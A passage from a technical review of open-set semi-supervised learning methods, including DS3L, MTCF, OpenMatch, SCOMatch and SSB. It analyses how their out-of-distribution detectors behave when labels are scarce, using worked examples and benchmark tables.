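Risk estimates can still be negative when the classes are kept separate. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) uses one risk term for each known class and one for the pool. The pool term includes a subtracted constant, so it can go below zero in a finite sample, and the method clips it. The estimator needs the share of every class instead of a single π, and the risk term for cats has to be estimated from the twenty labelled cats alone. Negative risks also occur in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset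 Membership Queries* (2026), where there are no ID or OOD samples and annotators only say whether a label lies in a given set. That estimate is also a weighted difference of two sample averages.

Other parts of the argument do not carry over. The classifier that separates cats from dogs has true examples of both, so its loss needs no subtraction and cannot go negative. It can still overfit in the ordinary sense, by fitting its forty photographs better than new ones. A detector head trained only on labelled photographs, with dogs as the negatives for cats, also lacks the specific incentive described here, because its loss never treats the pool as OOD. It may just as easily accept foxes as reject unfamiliar cats, and we cannot predict which from the experiments on positive-unlabelled learning.

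## Detectors with their own weights: DS3L, MTCF and OpenMatch

DS3L, MTCF and OpenMatch, three open-set systems from 2020 and 2021, add trained weights to select which photographs in the unlabelled pool the classifier should learn from. Each system uses the forty labelled photographs of cats and dogs differently to train these weights. DS3L tunes them to lower the classifier's loss on the labelled photographs. MTCF trains them to separate the labelled set from the pool, and OpenMatch trains them to tell each known class from the others.

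### DS3L: a weighting network tuned on the labelled loss

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, designed DS3L to stop unknown classes from making a semi-supervised classifier worse than one trained on the labels alone. It has two sets of parameters: θ for the classifier, and α for a weighting network w(x; α) that outputs how much each pool photograph should count. For a given α, the classifier minimises

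Σ_labelled ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_pool w(x; α) Ω(x; θ)

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. Ω is a loss that needs no label, in their main experiments the squared difference between the predictions for an image and for a noisy copy of it. Call the resulting classifier θ̂(α). The outer level then looks for the α that minimises

Σ_labelled ℓ(x, y; θ̂(α))

So θ learns from the labels and the weighted pool, while α learns only from the labels, through the effect of its weights on θ.

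Solving this exactly would mean retraining the classifier for every trial value of α. Guo and colleagues instead alternate single gradient steps on θ and α, which takes about three times as long as ordinary training. The step on α uses the chain rule. If the step on θ has size η, one extra unit of weight on a pool photograph changes the labelled loss by approximately

−η × (gradient of the labelled loss) · (gradient of Ω for that photograph)

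In an invented example, a two-parameter classifier has η = 0.1 and a labelled gradient of (1, 0). A cat photograph in the unlabelled pool has an Ω gradient of (0.8, 0.3), and a fox photograph has an Ω gradient of (−0.5, 0.9). An extra unit of weight on the cat lowers the labelled loss by 0.08, while the same weight on the fox raises it by 0.05. The step on α therefore gives more weight to photographs like the cat and less to those like the fox.

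The weight measures a photograph's usefulness, not the probability that it is ID. A photograph of a fox gets a high weight if its gradient helps separate cats from dogs. Saito and colleagues similarly criticise DS3L for having no objective for separating inliers from outliers.

Using the same forty labelled photographs at both levels is a bigger worry. A large network soon fits them almost perfectly, so the gradient of its labelled loss shrinks. If the gradient in the example falls from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0), the two effects fall to 0.0008 and 0.0005, and once the labelled loss reaches zero, the weighting network stops learning. A separate labelled set for the outer level would keep its gradient from vanishing, but would use up scarce labels.

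Guo and colleagues prove that DS3L's labelled loss is never higher than that of a classifier trained on the labels alone, a property they call safeness. But they define that classifier as the one with the lowest possible labelled loss, so the theorem can show only that DS3L matches this minimum. A network that has memorised every label also matches it, so the theorem gives no protection against overfitting.

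DS3L's other guarantee concerns new data. It bounds the gap between the learned weighting function and the best one by a term of order √(d ln n / n), where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters in α. The paper argues that d is usually in the hundreds, compared with millions for the classifier, so fewer labels are needed. The reasoning is sensible, but the bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. With d = 100 and 95% confidence, the main term is about 5.3 for 60 labels and 1.1 for 2,400, while two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

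The DS3L experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used ten labelled images of each of six digits and 30,000 unlabelled images of all ten. Only 60 labels therefore guided the training of a weighting function with perhaps hundreds of parameters. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 400 labelled images of each of six animals, 2,400 in all, and the other four classes supplied the outliers.

On the digits, DS3L detected unknown classes well even with 60 labels, and its AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 as their share of the pool rose from 10% to 60%. Digits are easy, though, and a baseline that used only the classifier's confidence scored between 0.93 and 0.96. On CIFAR-10, DS3L scored between 0.90 and 0.96 and the baseline between 0.85 and 0.92. Guo and colleagues did not vary the number of labels within either dataset, so these results can't show how having fewer labels affects the weighting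 network.

They also report that several semi-supervised methods fell below the labels-only classifier once 40% of the pool came from unknown classes, while DS3L still beat that classifier at more than 60%. Later work makes that comparison less impressive. Saito and colleagues left DS3L out of their tests because its reported error on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class exceeded 20%, while their own labels-only network had an error of 20.0%. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, found that FixMatch lost no significant accuracy on CIFAR-10 when outliers made up less than 40% of the pool. Much of the harm DS3L repairs may therefore have come from the older methods it was built on.

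### MTCF: an OOD head that rewrites its own targets

The multi-task curriculum framework (MTCF) attaches a second output, the OOD head, to the classification network. Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, also store a score for every pool image, which serves as the head's training target. They use 1 for OOD, but in the convention used here the head outputs h(x), its estimate that x is ID, and s_i is the stored ID score. The head's loss is

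−(1/n) Σ_labelled log h(x) − (1/m) Σ_pool { s_i log h(x_i) + (1 − s_i) log[1 − h(x_i)] }

for n labelled and m pool images. Training goes as follows.

1. Set every s_i to 0, as if the whole pool were OOD, and train on this loss.
2. From the tenth epoch onwards, replace each s_i with the head's current output h(x_i) after every epoch.
3. After 100 epochs, start training the classifier as well. It learns from the labelled images and from the pool images that Otsu's method places on the ID side. This selection is the curriculum, and it changes as the scores change.

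For the classifier, Yu and colleagues used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that guesses labels for unlabelled images and trains on blends of images. The MixMatch loss and the head's loss both train the shared network. Each stored score is a copy of the head's latest output, so the scores are not really free values.

At the start this is the comparison of labelled set and pool that Blanchard and colleagues analysed. Copying the outputs back changes what the head learns. Suppose the head could fit its targets perfectly, on unlimited data, in every round. At a given x it would then output a weighted average of the labelled target 1 and the current pool target, which gives

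1 − h_new(x) = [1 − h_old(x)] × p(x)/[p_in(x) + p(x)]

The factor on the right is below 1 wherever ID photographs can occur, so every such score climbs towards 1. For a clear cat in a half-and-half pool, the factor is 1/3 and the score rises as intended, from 0.67 to 0.89 to 0.96 over the first three rounds. But the score also rises for a photograph whose ID density is only a tenth of the pool density, such as a fox that looks slightly like a dog. Its posterior probability of being ID is 0.05, and its score starts at 0.09 but reaches 0.91 after 25 rounds. The scores stay in the same order, but they are no longer probabilities, and they become harder to separate with a threshold as they bunch together near 1.

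Real training changes the scores far less than this in each round, and memorisation can stop the changes altogether. Once the head outputs 1 for every labelled photograph, the labelled term has no gradient. The pool targets are the head's own outputs, so the pool term has no gradient either, and the scores stop changing. If this happened in the first ten epochs, nearly all the pool's cats and dogs would keep scores near 0.

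The loss is zero for any split of the pool into zeros and ones that the network can reproduce, including one that labels everything ID, so minimising it doesn't by itself favour a correct split. MTCF relies on the order in which a network learns. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network trained at a high learning rate is slow to memorise wrong labels, which should leave time to correct the targets of the pool's ID images.

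In the smallest setting, this head is trained on 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, all with target 1, and 54,750 pool images. Because the loss averages the two sets separately, each labelled image counts 219 times as much as a pool image. Each batch holds 64 images from each set, so during the main phase a labelled image appears about 262 times per epoch and a pool image about 1.2 times. This repetition makes it easy for a network to memorise the 250 labelled images.

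The table gives the percentage of the pool's ID images that the curriculum accepted. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a set of scene images.

| ID data and outliers | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 99.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, Tiny ImageNet | 84.3 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
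| SVHN, LSUN | 88.6 | 98.3 | 99.7 |

On SVHN, the head trained with 250 labels rejected 11% to 16% of the ID images, while nearly everything it accepted was ID. A head that has overfitted its labelled images would also reject ID images that look unfamiliar. But this head's AUROC against Tiny ImageNet was 0.996, so its ranking was almost perfect and the rejected ID images lay just on the wrong side of the threshold. The rejections did little harm to the classifier, whose accuracy of 95.2% was slightly better than that of MixMatch without a detector.

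The number of labels made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the outliers were so easy to detect. Yu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and two kinds of random noise as outliers. In a harder trial, with CIFAR-10's animals as the known classes and its vehicles as outliers, the curriculum accepted 98% of the ID images, and 94% of the images it accepted were ID. Zhao, Li and colleagues argue in *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) that MTCF depends heavily on its detector and does poorly when ID and OOD images are hard to tell apart.

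### OpenMatch: one head for each known class

Each of OpenMatch's sub-classifiers is a head for one known class j and outputs the probability p_j(x) that x belongs to that class. Unlike the outputs of an ordinary classifier, these probabilities need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low for the same photograph. At test time, the classifier picks the most likely class, and OpenMatch treats the photograph as OOD if that class's head outputs a probability below 0.5. This requires neither a value for π nor a threshold fitted to the pool.

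For a labelled photograph of class y, the heads' loss is

−log p_y(x) − log[1 − p_k(x)]

where k is the wrong class whose head gives the highest probability. Suppose hamsters are a third known class, and a labelled cat gets 0.9 from the cat head, 0.3 from the dog head and 0.05 from the hamster head. The loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7, or 0.46. The cat head learns to go higher and the dog head to go lower, while the hamster head learns nothing from this cat. Concentrating on the hardest wrong class is meant to place each head's boundary close to its own class.

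This leaves few labels for each head. With 2,500 labels on CIFAR-100, each of the 100 heads has 25 positive examples. Each labelled image is also a negative for one other head, so a head gets 25 negatives on average in each pass through the labelled set. If a head is a single linear layer on the 512 features used in the ProSub experiments, it has 512 weights that affect the decision, or about 20 for each positive example. With only cats and dogs, each head would have 20 positives and 20 negatives. MTCF's single head trains on all 2,500 labelled images, though they all have the same target.

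Two further losses train the heads on the unlabelled pool. One, entropy minimisation, pushes each head's output for every pool photograph towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the dog head gives a fox 0.4, the loss pushes that score towards 0, but it would push a score of 0.6 towards 1. Saito and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.1.

OpenMatch's other loss, soft consistency, penalises the squared difference between each head's outputs for two random crops of the same pool photograph. If the dog head gives a fox 0.7 for one crop and 0.4 for the other, the probabilities of "dog" and "not dog" each differ by 0.3, so the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. "Soft" means that OpenMatch compares the probabilities without first rounding them to a yes or no. There are no labelled foxes to correct a wrong guess, so rounding would risk training on the error.

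The consistency loss reduces one kind of overfitting. If a head recognises its twenty cats by small accidental details, its output will change when a crop removes those details, and the loss penalises such changes across the whole pool. But it can't correct a mistake that the head makes consistently, such as rejecting every Siamese cat, because the loss is zero when the outputs agree across crops.

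After ten epochs, OpenMatch also starts applying FixMatch to the pool photographs that the heads accept. The heads then influence the shared features by selecting these photographs as well as through their own losses.

Saito and colleagues measured the effect of consistency on CIFAR-10, with the six animal classes as ID and FixMatch switched off. Consistency raised AUROC from about 0.61 to 0.81 with 50 labels per class, and from 0.76 to 0.97 with 400. The gain is about 0.2 in both cases, so consistency does not replace missing labels, and heads trained with 400 labels per class still score about 0.15 higher than heads trained with 50.

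### How detection changes with the number of labels

Turning FixMatch back on removes that gap completely. The table gives AUROCs from Saito and colleagues' main tests. The labels-only network has the same one-vs-all heads as OpenMatch but is trained without the unlabelled pool.

| ID/OOD classes | Labels per class | Labels only | MTCF | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6/4 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
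| CIFAR-10, 6/4 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 6/4 | 400 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, 55/45 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, 55/45 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, 80/20 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 80/20 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Heads trained only on labels get worse as labels become scarce. With every CIFAR-10 training label for the known classes, they reach an AUROC of 0.89. OpenMatch barely changes over the same range. MTCF also barely changes, except in the last pair of rows, where its AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.73 when the number of labels doubles. The standard deviations for those two results are 0.025 and 0.035 over three runs, so the fall may be partly noise.

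The label counts exclude the validation set that Saito and colleagues used for tuning, which had another 50 labelled images per known class on both CIFAR datasets. The runs with 50 training labels per known class therefore used 100 in total. All the validation images come from known classes, so the tuning used no labelled outliers.

Wallin and colleagues tested the systems with whole datasets as outliers. The figures below come from the 2023 paper and from the table they later published with ProSub. They rebuilt MTCF on FixMatch instead of MixMatch and used the original code for OpenMatch. Their labels-only network computes its detection score from the classifier's outputs, without an extra head.

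| ID data, OOD data | Total labels | Labels only | MTCF | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 (early stopping) |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 (early stopping) |

MTCF's detector did not improve on CIFAR-100 when it was given four times as many labelled images. Its AUROC went from 0.82 to 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each label count, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 62.9%. These results do not fit a simple account in which MTCF's detector is weak mainly because too few labels make it overfit.

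The flat AUROC doesn't rule out overfitting in the head. A network of this size can memorise 10,000 images as well as 2,500, and the AUROC could also be flat if the head had memorised its labelled set at both counts. As in positive-unlabelled learning, memorisation lowers the loss at any label count. Comparing the head's outputs on its labelled images with its outputs on held-out images of the same classes would test for overfitting, but neither paper reports this comparison.

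OpenMatch fits the simple account better, since its AUROC rises with the number of labels on both datasets. But AUROC in the labels-only column rises more steeply, by 0.12 and 0.10, and that network has no detector weights to overfit. In Saito and colleagues' tests, the labels-only network with trained heads gained a similar 0.13 when its CIFAR-10 labels increased eightfold. The two experiments use different classes and scores, so the match may be a coincidence. But scarce labels clearly harm detection even without a separate head, probably because a network trained on few images learns poor features, which make any score computed from them poor too.

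### What the OpenMatch collapses show

Wallin and colleagues found that OpenMatch often performed well on CIFAR-100 for part of the training and then collapsed. In one setting with 2,500 labels, it ended at 18.7% accuracy, while the labels-only network reached 33.2%. The two early-stopping entries in the table come from their attempt to compare it fairly. They followed the official OpenMatch code, which sets aside 50 labelled images per class and keeps the version of the model that classifies them best.

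On CIFAR-100 the validation set takes 5,000 extra labels, twice as many as the 2,500 used for training. SeFOSS didn't collapse and needed no validation set, so Wallin and colleagues trained it on those images too. Its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 76.2% and its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83. OpenMatch, with the same 7,500 labels in total, reached 63.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.86, so a user with few labels would have to weigh its better detection against accuracy 13 points lower.

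Overfitting to the labels can't easily explain an accuracy of 18.7%, because the labels-only network could overfit the same labels and still did much better. Something in the training on the pool must have done harm. A collapse after a good start does look like overfitting, though, and keeping an earlier version of the model is a standard remedy for that.

One possible explanation is feedback within OpenMatch. The heads select the photographs that FixMatch trains on, and that training changes the shared features the heads use for their next selection. If the heads start accepting the wrong photographs, the run could get steadily worse, whether the first mistakes came from overfitted heads or another cause. Recording which photographs the heads accepted in each epoch would help to separate these causes, but Wallin and colleagues report only the final results.

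Early stopping on the validation set also failed to repair OpenMatch's outlier detection when the outliers were images of random noise, which should have been the easiest case. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUROC was 0.42 with 2,500 labels and 0.24 with 10,000. The standard deviation at 2,500 labels was 0.47, so some runs must have separated the noise almost perfectly while others ranked it as more ID than the real photographs. A validation set without outliers only measures accuracy on known classes, which can't reveal this failure.

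## SCOMatch and other repairs for overfitted boundaries

On CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class, OpenMatch separates outliers from the six known classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 on the outlier classes in the pool. *SSB* (Fan, Kukleva and colleagues, 2023) reports that with 25 labels per class, this AUROC fell to 0.62 and accuracy on the known classes fell from 91.3% to 54.9%. FixMatch, which has no detector, still reached 91.9% accuracy with 25 labels per class, so the labels were enough for classification and OpenMatch's failure has something to do with its detector.

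The drop has four plausible explanations. The detector may have too many weights for 150 labelled photographs and memorise them. The labelled photographs may not be representative of their classes. For example, if every labelled cat is a tabby, even a detector with two parameters can reject Siamese cats. The network may also train on its own early mistakes, making them permanent. Classification and detection may need different features from the network they share. Halving the number of labels can worsen all four problems, so we can't tell from the drop alone which one is responsible.

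### The case for unrepresentative labels

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SCOMatch* that the first boundary between ID and OOD overfits because a handful of labelled samples differs from the whole ID population. Self-training then starts from that boundary and can't correct it. They call this overtrusting the labelled data. They argue that ordinary semi-supervised learning avoids the problem because every class has labels from the start and can refine its own boundary, whereas in the open-set case the OOD region is whatever the known classes leave over.

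Wang and colleagues' evidence is mostly indirect. On CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class, they counted correct and wrong pseudo-labels during training. FixMatch, OpenMatch and IOMatch (a 2023 method that also gives outliers a class of their own) produced either many wrong pseudo-labels or fewer correct ones than SCOMatch did. Confusion matrices and plots of the features show the same pattern. A boundary overfitted to unrepresentative labels would produce this pattern, but so would a detector with too many weights or a conflict between the tasks. They do not report a direct test, which would keep the number of labels fixed and compare typical labelled cats with unusual ones.

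### Filling an extra class from a queue

SCOMatch gives the outliers labelled examples of their own. It has one output head with K + 1 classes, where K is the number of known classes and the extra class stands for OOD. Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the K + 1 probabilities for every pool photograph in the batch, and note the highest one among the known classes. Put the photograph for which this number is lowest into a queue, and drop the oldest photograph from the queue.
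2. Train the head on the labelled photographs with their true labels and on photographs drawn from the queue with the label "OOD".
3. Give a pseudo-label, which may be "OOD", to each pool photograph whose top probability passes a threshold.
4. Use all these pseudo-labels to train the (K + 1)-way output. Use those that name a known class a second time, in a K-way loss that ignores the OOD output.

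Suppose the head gives a horse probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.75 for OOD, and gives a Siamese cat 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The highest known-class probability is 0.15 for the horse and 0.40 for the Siamese cat, so the horse, with the lower value, enters the queue. Early in training the OOD output is untrained, and the Siamese cat may well have the lower value instead. The first choices therefore still depend on the labelled photographs, as they do in the methods that Wang and colleagues criticise. Unlike in those methods, mistakes are temporary, because the queue holds only eight photographs per known class. With cats and dogs it would hold 16, so the Siamese cat would leave after 16 steps unless the head picked it again. Wang and colleagues found that the queue was noisy at first but soon held mostly true outliers, even with 50 unknown classes.

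The threshold for an OOD pseudo-label changes during training. It equals the threshold for known classes times the ratio of confidently OOD photographs to confidently ID ones, within fixed limits. If 300 photographs are confidently OOD and 600 confidently ID, a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.475. Lowering the threshold is meant to admit more pseudo-labels for a class that is hard to learn, but the ratio also depends on the ID share π. In a pool with 10% outliers, the ratio would be about one ninth even if the network had learned the OOD class perfectly. The threshold would then stay low, and ID photographs the network is unsure about could be labelled OOD.

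### Gains with 25 labels per class

The table gives accuracy on the known classes, then AUROC on the outlier classes that also occur in the pool. SSB is Fan and colleagues' own method.

| ID/OOD classes, labels per class | FixMatch | OpenMatch | SSB | SCOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 6/4, 25 | 91.9 / 0.37 | 54.9 / 0.62 | 91.7 / 0.99 | 94.1 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 6/4, 50 | 91.3 / 0.39 | 91.3 / 0.99 | 92.2 / 1.00 | 94.0 / 1.00 |
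| CIFAR-100 55/45, 25 | 69.9 / 0.54 | 67.1 / 0.85 | 70.6 / 0.89 | 71.1 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 55/45, 50 | 73.3 / 0.56 | 71.9 / 0.87 | 73.7 / 0.91 | 74.3 / 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 80/20, 25 | 63.6 / 0.41 | 52.1 / 0.75 | 64.2 / 0.90 | 64.4 / 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 80/20, 50 | 67.1 / 0.44 | 66.9 / 0.86 | 68.0 / 0.85 | 70.0 / 0.85 |

SCOMatch avoids OpenMatch's drop at 25 labels, but so does SSB. At 25 labels, SCOMatch is 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2 points more accurate than the strongest rival in each setting (IOMatch on CIFAR-10), and the last two gains are smaller than the spread between its own runs. The paper's headline gain of 13.4 points comes from Tiny ImageNet with 100 labels per class, in a comparison that leaves out SSB. On the CIFAR-10 part of that benchmark, with 30% outliers, SCOMatch reached 92.2%, but Fan and colleagues had already reported 92.5%. With 80 known classes, both methods also get worse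 at detecting outliers when the number of labels doubles, which a shortage of labels cannot explain.

The ablations use 25 labels per class, with 55 known classes on CIFAR-100.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 91.7 / 0.37 | 69.9 / 0.54 |
| Separate K-way and (K + 1)-way heads | 90.5 / 0.61 | 69.1 / 0.72 |
| One head, no K-way self-training | 93.2 / 0.99 | 68.7 / 0.89 |
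| One head, no (K + 1)-way self-training | 93.5 / 0.91 | 69.0 / 0.75 |
| Full SCOMatch | 94.4 / 0.99 | 73.3 / 0.91 |

The full version's 73.3% is two points above its average in the main comparison, so the four-point gains on CIFAR-100 may be partly luck.

Splitting the head in two harms detection the most. On CIFAR-10 the second head adds fewer than 1,000 weights to a network of about 1.5 million, so the added size is probably not the cause. Wang and colleagues give two reasons: the heads pull the shared features in different directions, and only labelled ID photographs supervise the K-way head. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The ablations also don't replace the queue with outliers chosen by a detector trained only on labelled data, which would have tested the overtrusting argument directly.

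### Separate features for the two tasks

SSB keeps two heads, a classifier and a detector, and puts extra layers in front of each. The classifier trains on every pool photograph that gets a confident pseudo-label, whether or not the photograph is ID. This pulls foxes towards dogs in the shared features, while training the detector, a set of one-vs-all heads like OpenMatch's, pushes them apart. The extra layers, which Fan and colleagues call projections, transform the shared features differently for each task. The detector also learns from "pseudo-negatives", since it is much easier to tell that a horse isn't a dog than to tell what it is. If the dog head gives a photograph a probability below 0.01, the photograph serves as a negative example for that head.

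Fan and colleagues' tests of the projections come closest to isolating the effect of extra weights, because they use the same backbone, pool and 150 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs throughout. Without projections, the AUROC, averaged over outliers from the pool and outliers absent from it, was 0.63. One projection shared by both heads raised it only to 0.64, while separate projections raised it to 0.95. The extra weights had almost no effect unless each head had its own projection, which is good evidence that the tasks conflict, at least in a system that trains its classifier on outliers.

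They also varied the size of the separate projections.

| Projection | Accuracy | AUROC, outliers in pool | AUROC, new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| One layer | 91.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Two layers, 128 units | 91.3 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Two layers, 1,024 units | 91.7 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Two layers, 2,048 units | 91.1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Four layers | 91.3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

In the version with 1,024 units, the first layer alone has about 131,000 weights, almost 900 for each labelled photograph. This detector is far better than one with none of these layers, whereas it should be far worse if the number of weights were the main cause of failure. The largest versions do slightly worse on new outliers, which might be overfitting. But the difference could also be chance, because each row comes from a single data split and SSB's AUROC on new outliers had a standard deviation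 of 0.024 in the main experiments.

This test is still confounded because changing the projections changes the classifier as well as the detector, and the detector also learns from the pool. The result therefore doesn't show that a large detector trained on labels alone would be safe.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed when detector training began. Average AUROC was 0.88 when training began at the first of 512 epochs, and rose steadily with later starts, to 0.95 when the detector trained only for the last 37 epochs. This rise is substantial, although they describe the results as similar and defer detector training to save computing time. It is consistent with overfitting, since a detector that trains for less time has fewer chances to memorise its labels. But the rise could also come from the detector spending less time disturbing the shared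 features and starting from better ones.

### Rejecting almost the whole pool

OpenMatch's accuracy of 54.9% came from accepting too few ID photographs rather than from a badly shaped boundary. Fan and colleagues used a one-vs-all detector to choose which pool photographs the classifier trained on, again with 25 labels per class on CIFAR-10. The detector accepted only 0.5% of the ID photographs, so the classifier had little to learn from beyond its labelled data.

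| How the classifier's pool photographs are chosen | ID photographs accepted | Share of accepted photographs that are ID | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, usual threshold | 0.5% | 95% | 47.2 | 0.58 |
| Detector, tuned threshold | 94% | 87% | 86.5 | 0.88 |
| Classifier confidence | 92% | 58% | 91.7 | 0.95 |

All three versions have the same weights and labels, and changing only the threshold raised AUROC by 0.30. As with ProSub's Otsu threshold, the change in AUROC must come from training, here from the better features the network learned once it had more photographs. Feedback from the detector's decisions can therefore do a lot of damage. However, tuning the threshold required the pool's true labels, so a user could not use this repair. Another comparison in the same paper gives 78.5% accuracy without confidence-based selection, which suggests that the detector doesn't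 always fail this completely.

In the last row, accuracy was highest even though more than 40% of the accepted photographs were OOD. When Fan and colleagues used true labels to remove the outliers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.3%, so in this test training on outliers with wrong pseudo-labels worked better than keeping them away from the classifier. They suggest that outliers which resemble a known class add useful variety, as pictures with a sea in the background do for the class "sea".

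Kong, Kim and colleagues (*Diversify and Conquer*, 2025) called the problem over-rejection and measured it with even fewer labels. They reran many methods with the same backbone, data splits and random seeds. On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch's balanced accuracy over the six known classes and the OOD class was 14.1% with 5 labels per class and 14.5% with 10. Labelling every photograph OOD would score one in seven, or 14.3%.

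The same reruns provide the best hint that extra weights can hurt. SSB's classifier doesn't depend on its detector's decisions, so over-rejection can't deprive it of training samples. Yet with 50 known CIFAR-100 classes, it trailed FixMatch by 2.0 points with 25 labels per class, 5.9 with 10 and 8.0 with 5. SSB's classifier has projection layers that FixMatch lacks, and these may overfit when each class has only five labelled images. But SSB also trains the shared network to detect outliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra weights.

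Kong and colleagues use more heads, training ten classifiers on shared features and penalising them for making statistically dependent predictions on the pool. Training on labelled cats and dogs keeps the heads in agreement on those classes, but there are no labels to make them agree on foxes. If two heads give a fox dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the absolute differences over both classes add up to 1.4, and the agreement score is exp(−1.4) = 0.25. A cat that gets cat probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 scores exp(−0.1) = 0.90. Photographs with low agreement get less weight in the classifier's loss.

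With 10 labels per class and 50 known CIFAR-100 classes, this reached 65.4% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for FixMatch and 64.1% for IOMatch. Performance rose with the number of heads and then levelled off, so adding detector weights again did not visibly hurt it. On CIFAR-10, IOMatch was better at classifying known classes and outliers together (75.1% against 71.5% with 10 labels). Kong and colleagues attribute this to their settings, which they tuned on CIFAR-100, and note that forced disagreement can be unstable when there are few classes.

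CaliMatch, a 2025 method, calibrates both the classifier and the detector. When a calibrated detector gives a probability of 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration is suited to correcting over-rejection because it gives the threshold a definite meaning. If a detector gives most pool cats 0.4 when 0.7 would be correct, a cut-off at 0.5 rejects them all, and rescaling the scores would let them pass. Rescaling alone can't change AUROC, so any gain in AUROC has to come from better selection during training. Calibration also needs examples with known answers, and in an open-set problem the out-of-distribution samples, such as foxes, have no labels.

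### Scoring photographs by transported mass

*Partial Optimal Transport Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, 2024) computes its training scores without a detector head. Optimal transport moves mass from one set of points to another so that the total distance moved, weighted by mass, is as small as possible. Each of the n labelled photographs in a batch starts with a mass of 1/n, and each of the m pool photographs can receive at most k/m. The distance between two photographs grows with the angle between their feature vectors. All the labelled mass must move, and a pool photograph's ID score is the mass it receives, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

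Suppose the labelled set has one cat photograph and one dog photograph, each with a mass of 0.5, and the unlabelled pool has one photograph each of a cat, a dog, a fox and a horse. With k = 2, each pool photograph can hold up to 0.5, and the optimal plan sends all the mass to the cat and dog. With k = 1, each can hold only 0.25, so all four fill up and the scores can't show which photographs are out-of-distribution.

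The choice of k is therefore an assumption about what share of the batch is ID. With k = 2, the mass must be spread over at least half the batch. If only a quarter of the batch is ID, outliers must receive at least half of the mass. If 80% is ID, the optimal plan can leave some ID samples with no mass. Ren and colleagues add a term that spreads the mass more evenly, which reduces both effects. On CIFAR-10, where about 60% of the pool is ID, the AUROC stayed above 0.99 for k between 1.5 and 2.5.

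With 80 known CIFAR-100 classes and 50 labels per class, the method reached 75.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 66.6% and 0.86 for OpenMatch. FixMatch alone reached 75.3% accuracy in the same test, and the method applies FixMatch to the pool without filtering it. Nearly all of the accuracy advantage over OpenMatch therefore comes from not using a detector to discard photographs, as in SSB. Ren and colleagues instead credit the detector for the gain.

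They argue that avoiding network outputs prevents the overfitting of MTCF and DS3L, but they don't measure overfitting. The transport costs depend on features from a network trained on the same few labels, so a batch of labelled tabbies can still leave a Siamese cat without mass. A test photograph has no labelled batch to compare it with, so the system trains an OOD head to reproduce the scores, with a target of 1 for every labelled photograph. The system therefore still uses a parameterised detector at test time, but the detector's targets for the unlabelled pool no longer come from its own outputs.

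*Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related repair that uses only the pool photographs whose loss gradient is close to the average gradient of the labelled photographs. Because the labelled set is again the reference point, the method can exclude useful ID photographs that differ from the labelled ones. Computing these gradients is slow, so a faster variant selects photographs by their loss instead. In an example on Tiny ImageNet, OpenMatch was more accurate with this variant than with the whole pool or none of it.

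### Leaving uncertain photographs unaligned

SkipAlign, the 2026 method of Choi and colleagues, is aimed at self-training on errors. It represents each known class by a prototype, an average direction in feature space. A pool photograph moves towards a prototype only if the classifier and the detector's head for that class are both confident. Every other photograph skips this pull, and training only pushes it away from the prototypes. For features z, prototypes μ_j and a predicted class c, the loss is

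−Φ sim(z, μ_c)/T + log Σ_j exp[sim(z, μ_j)/T]

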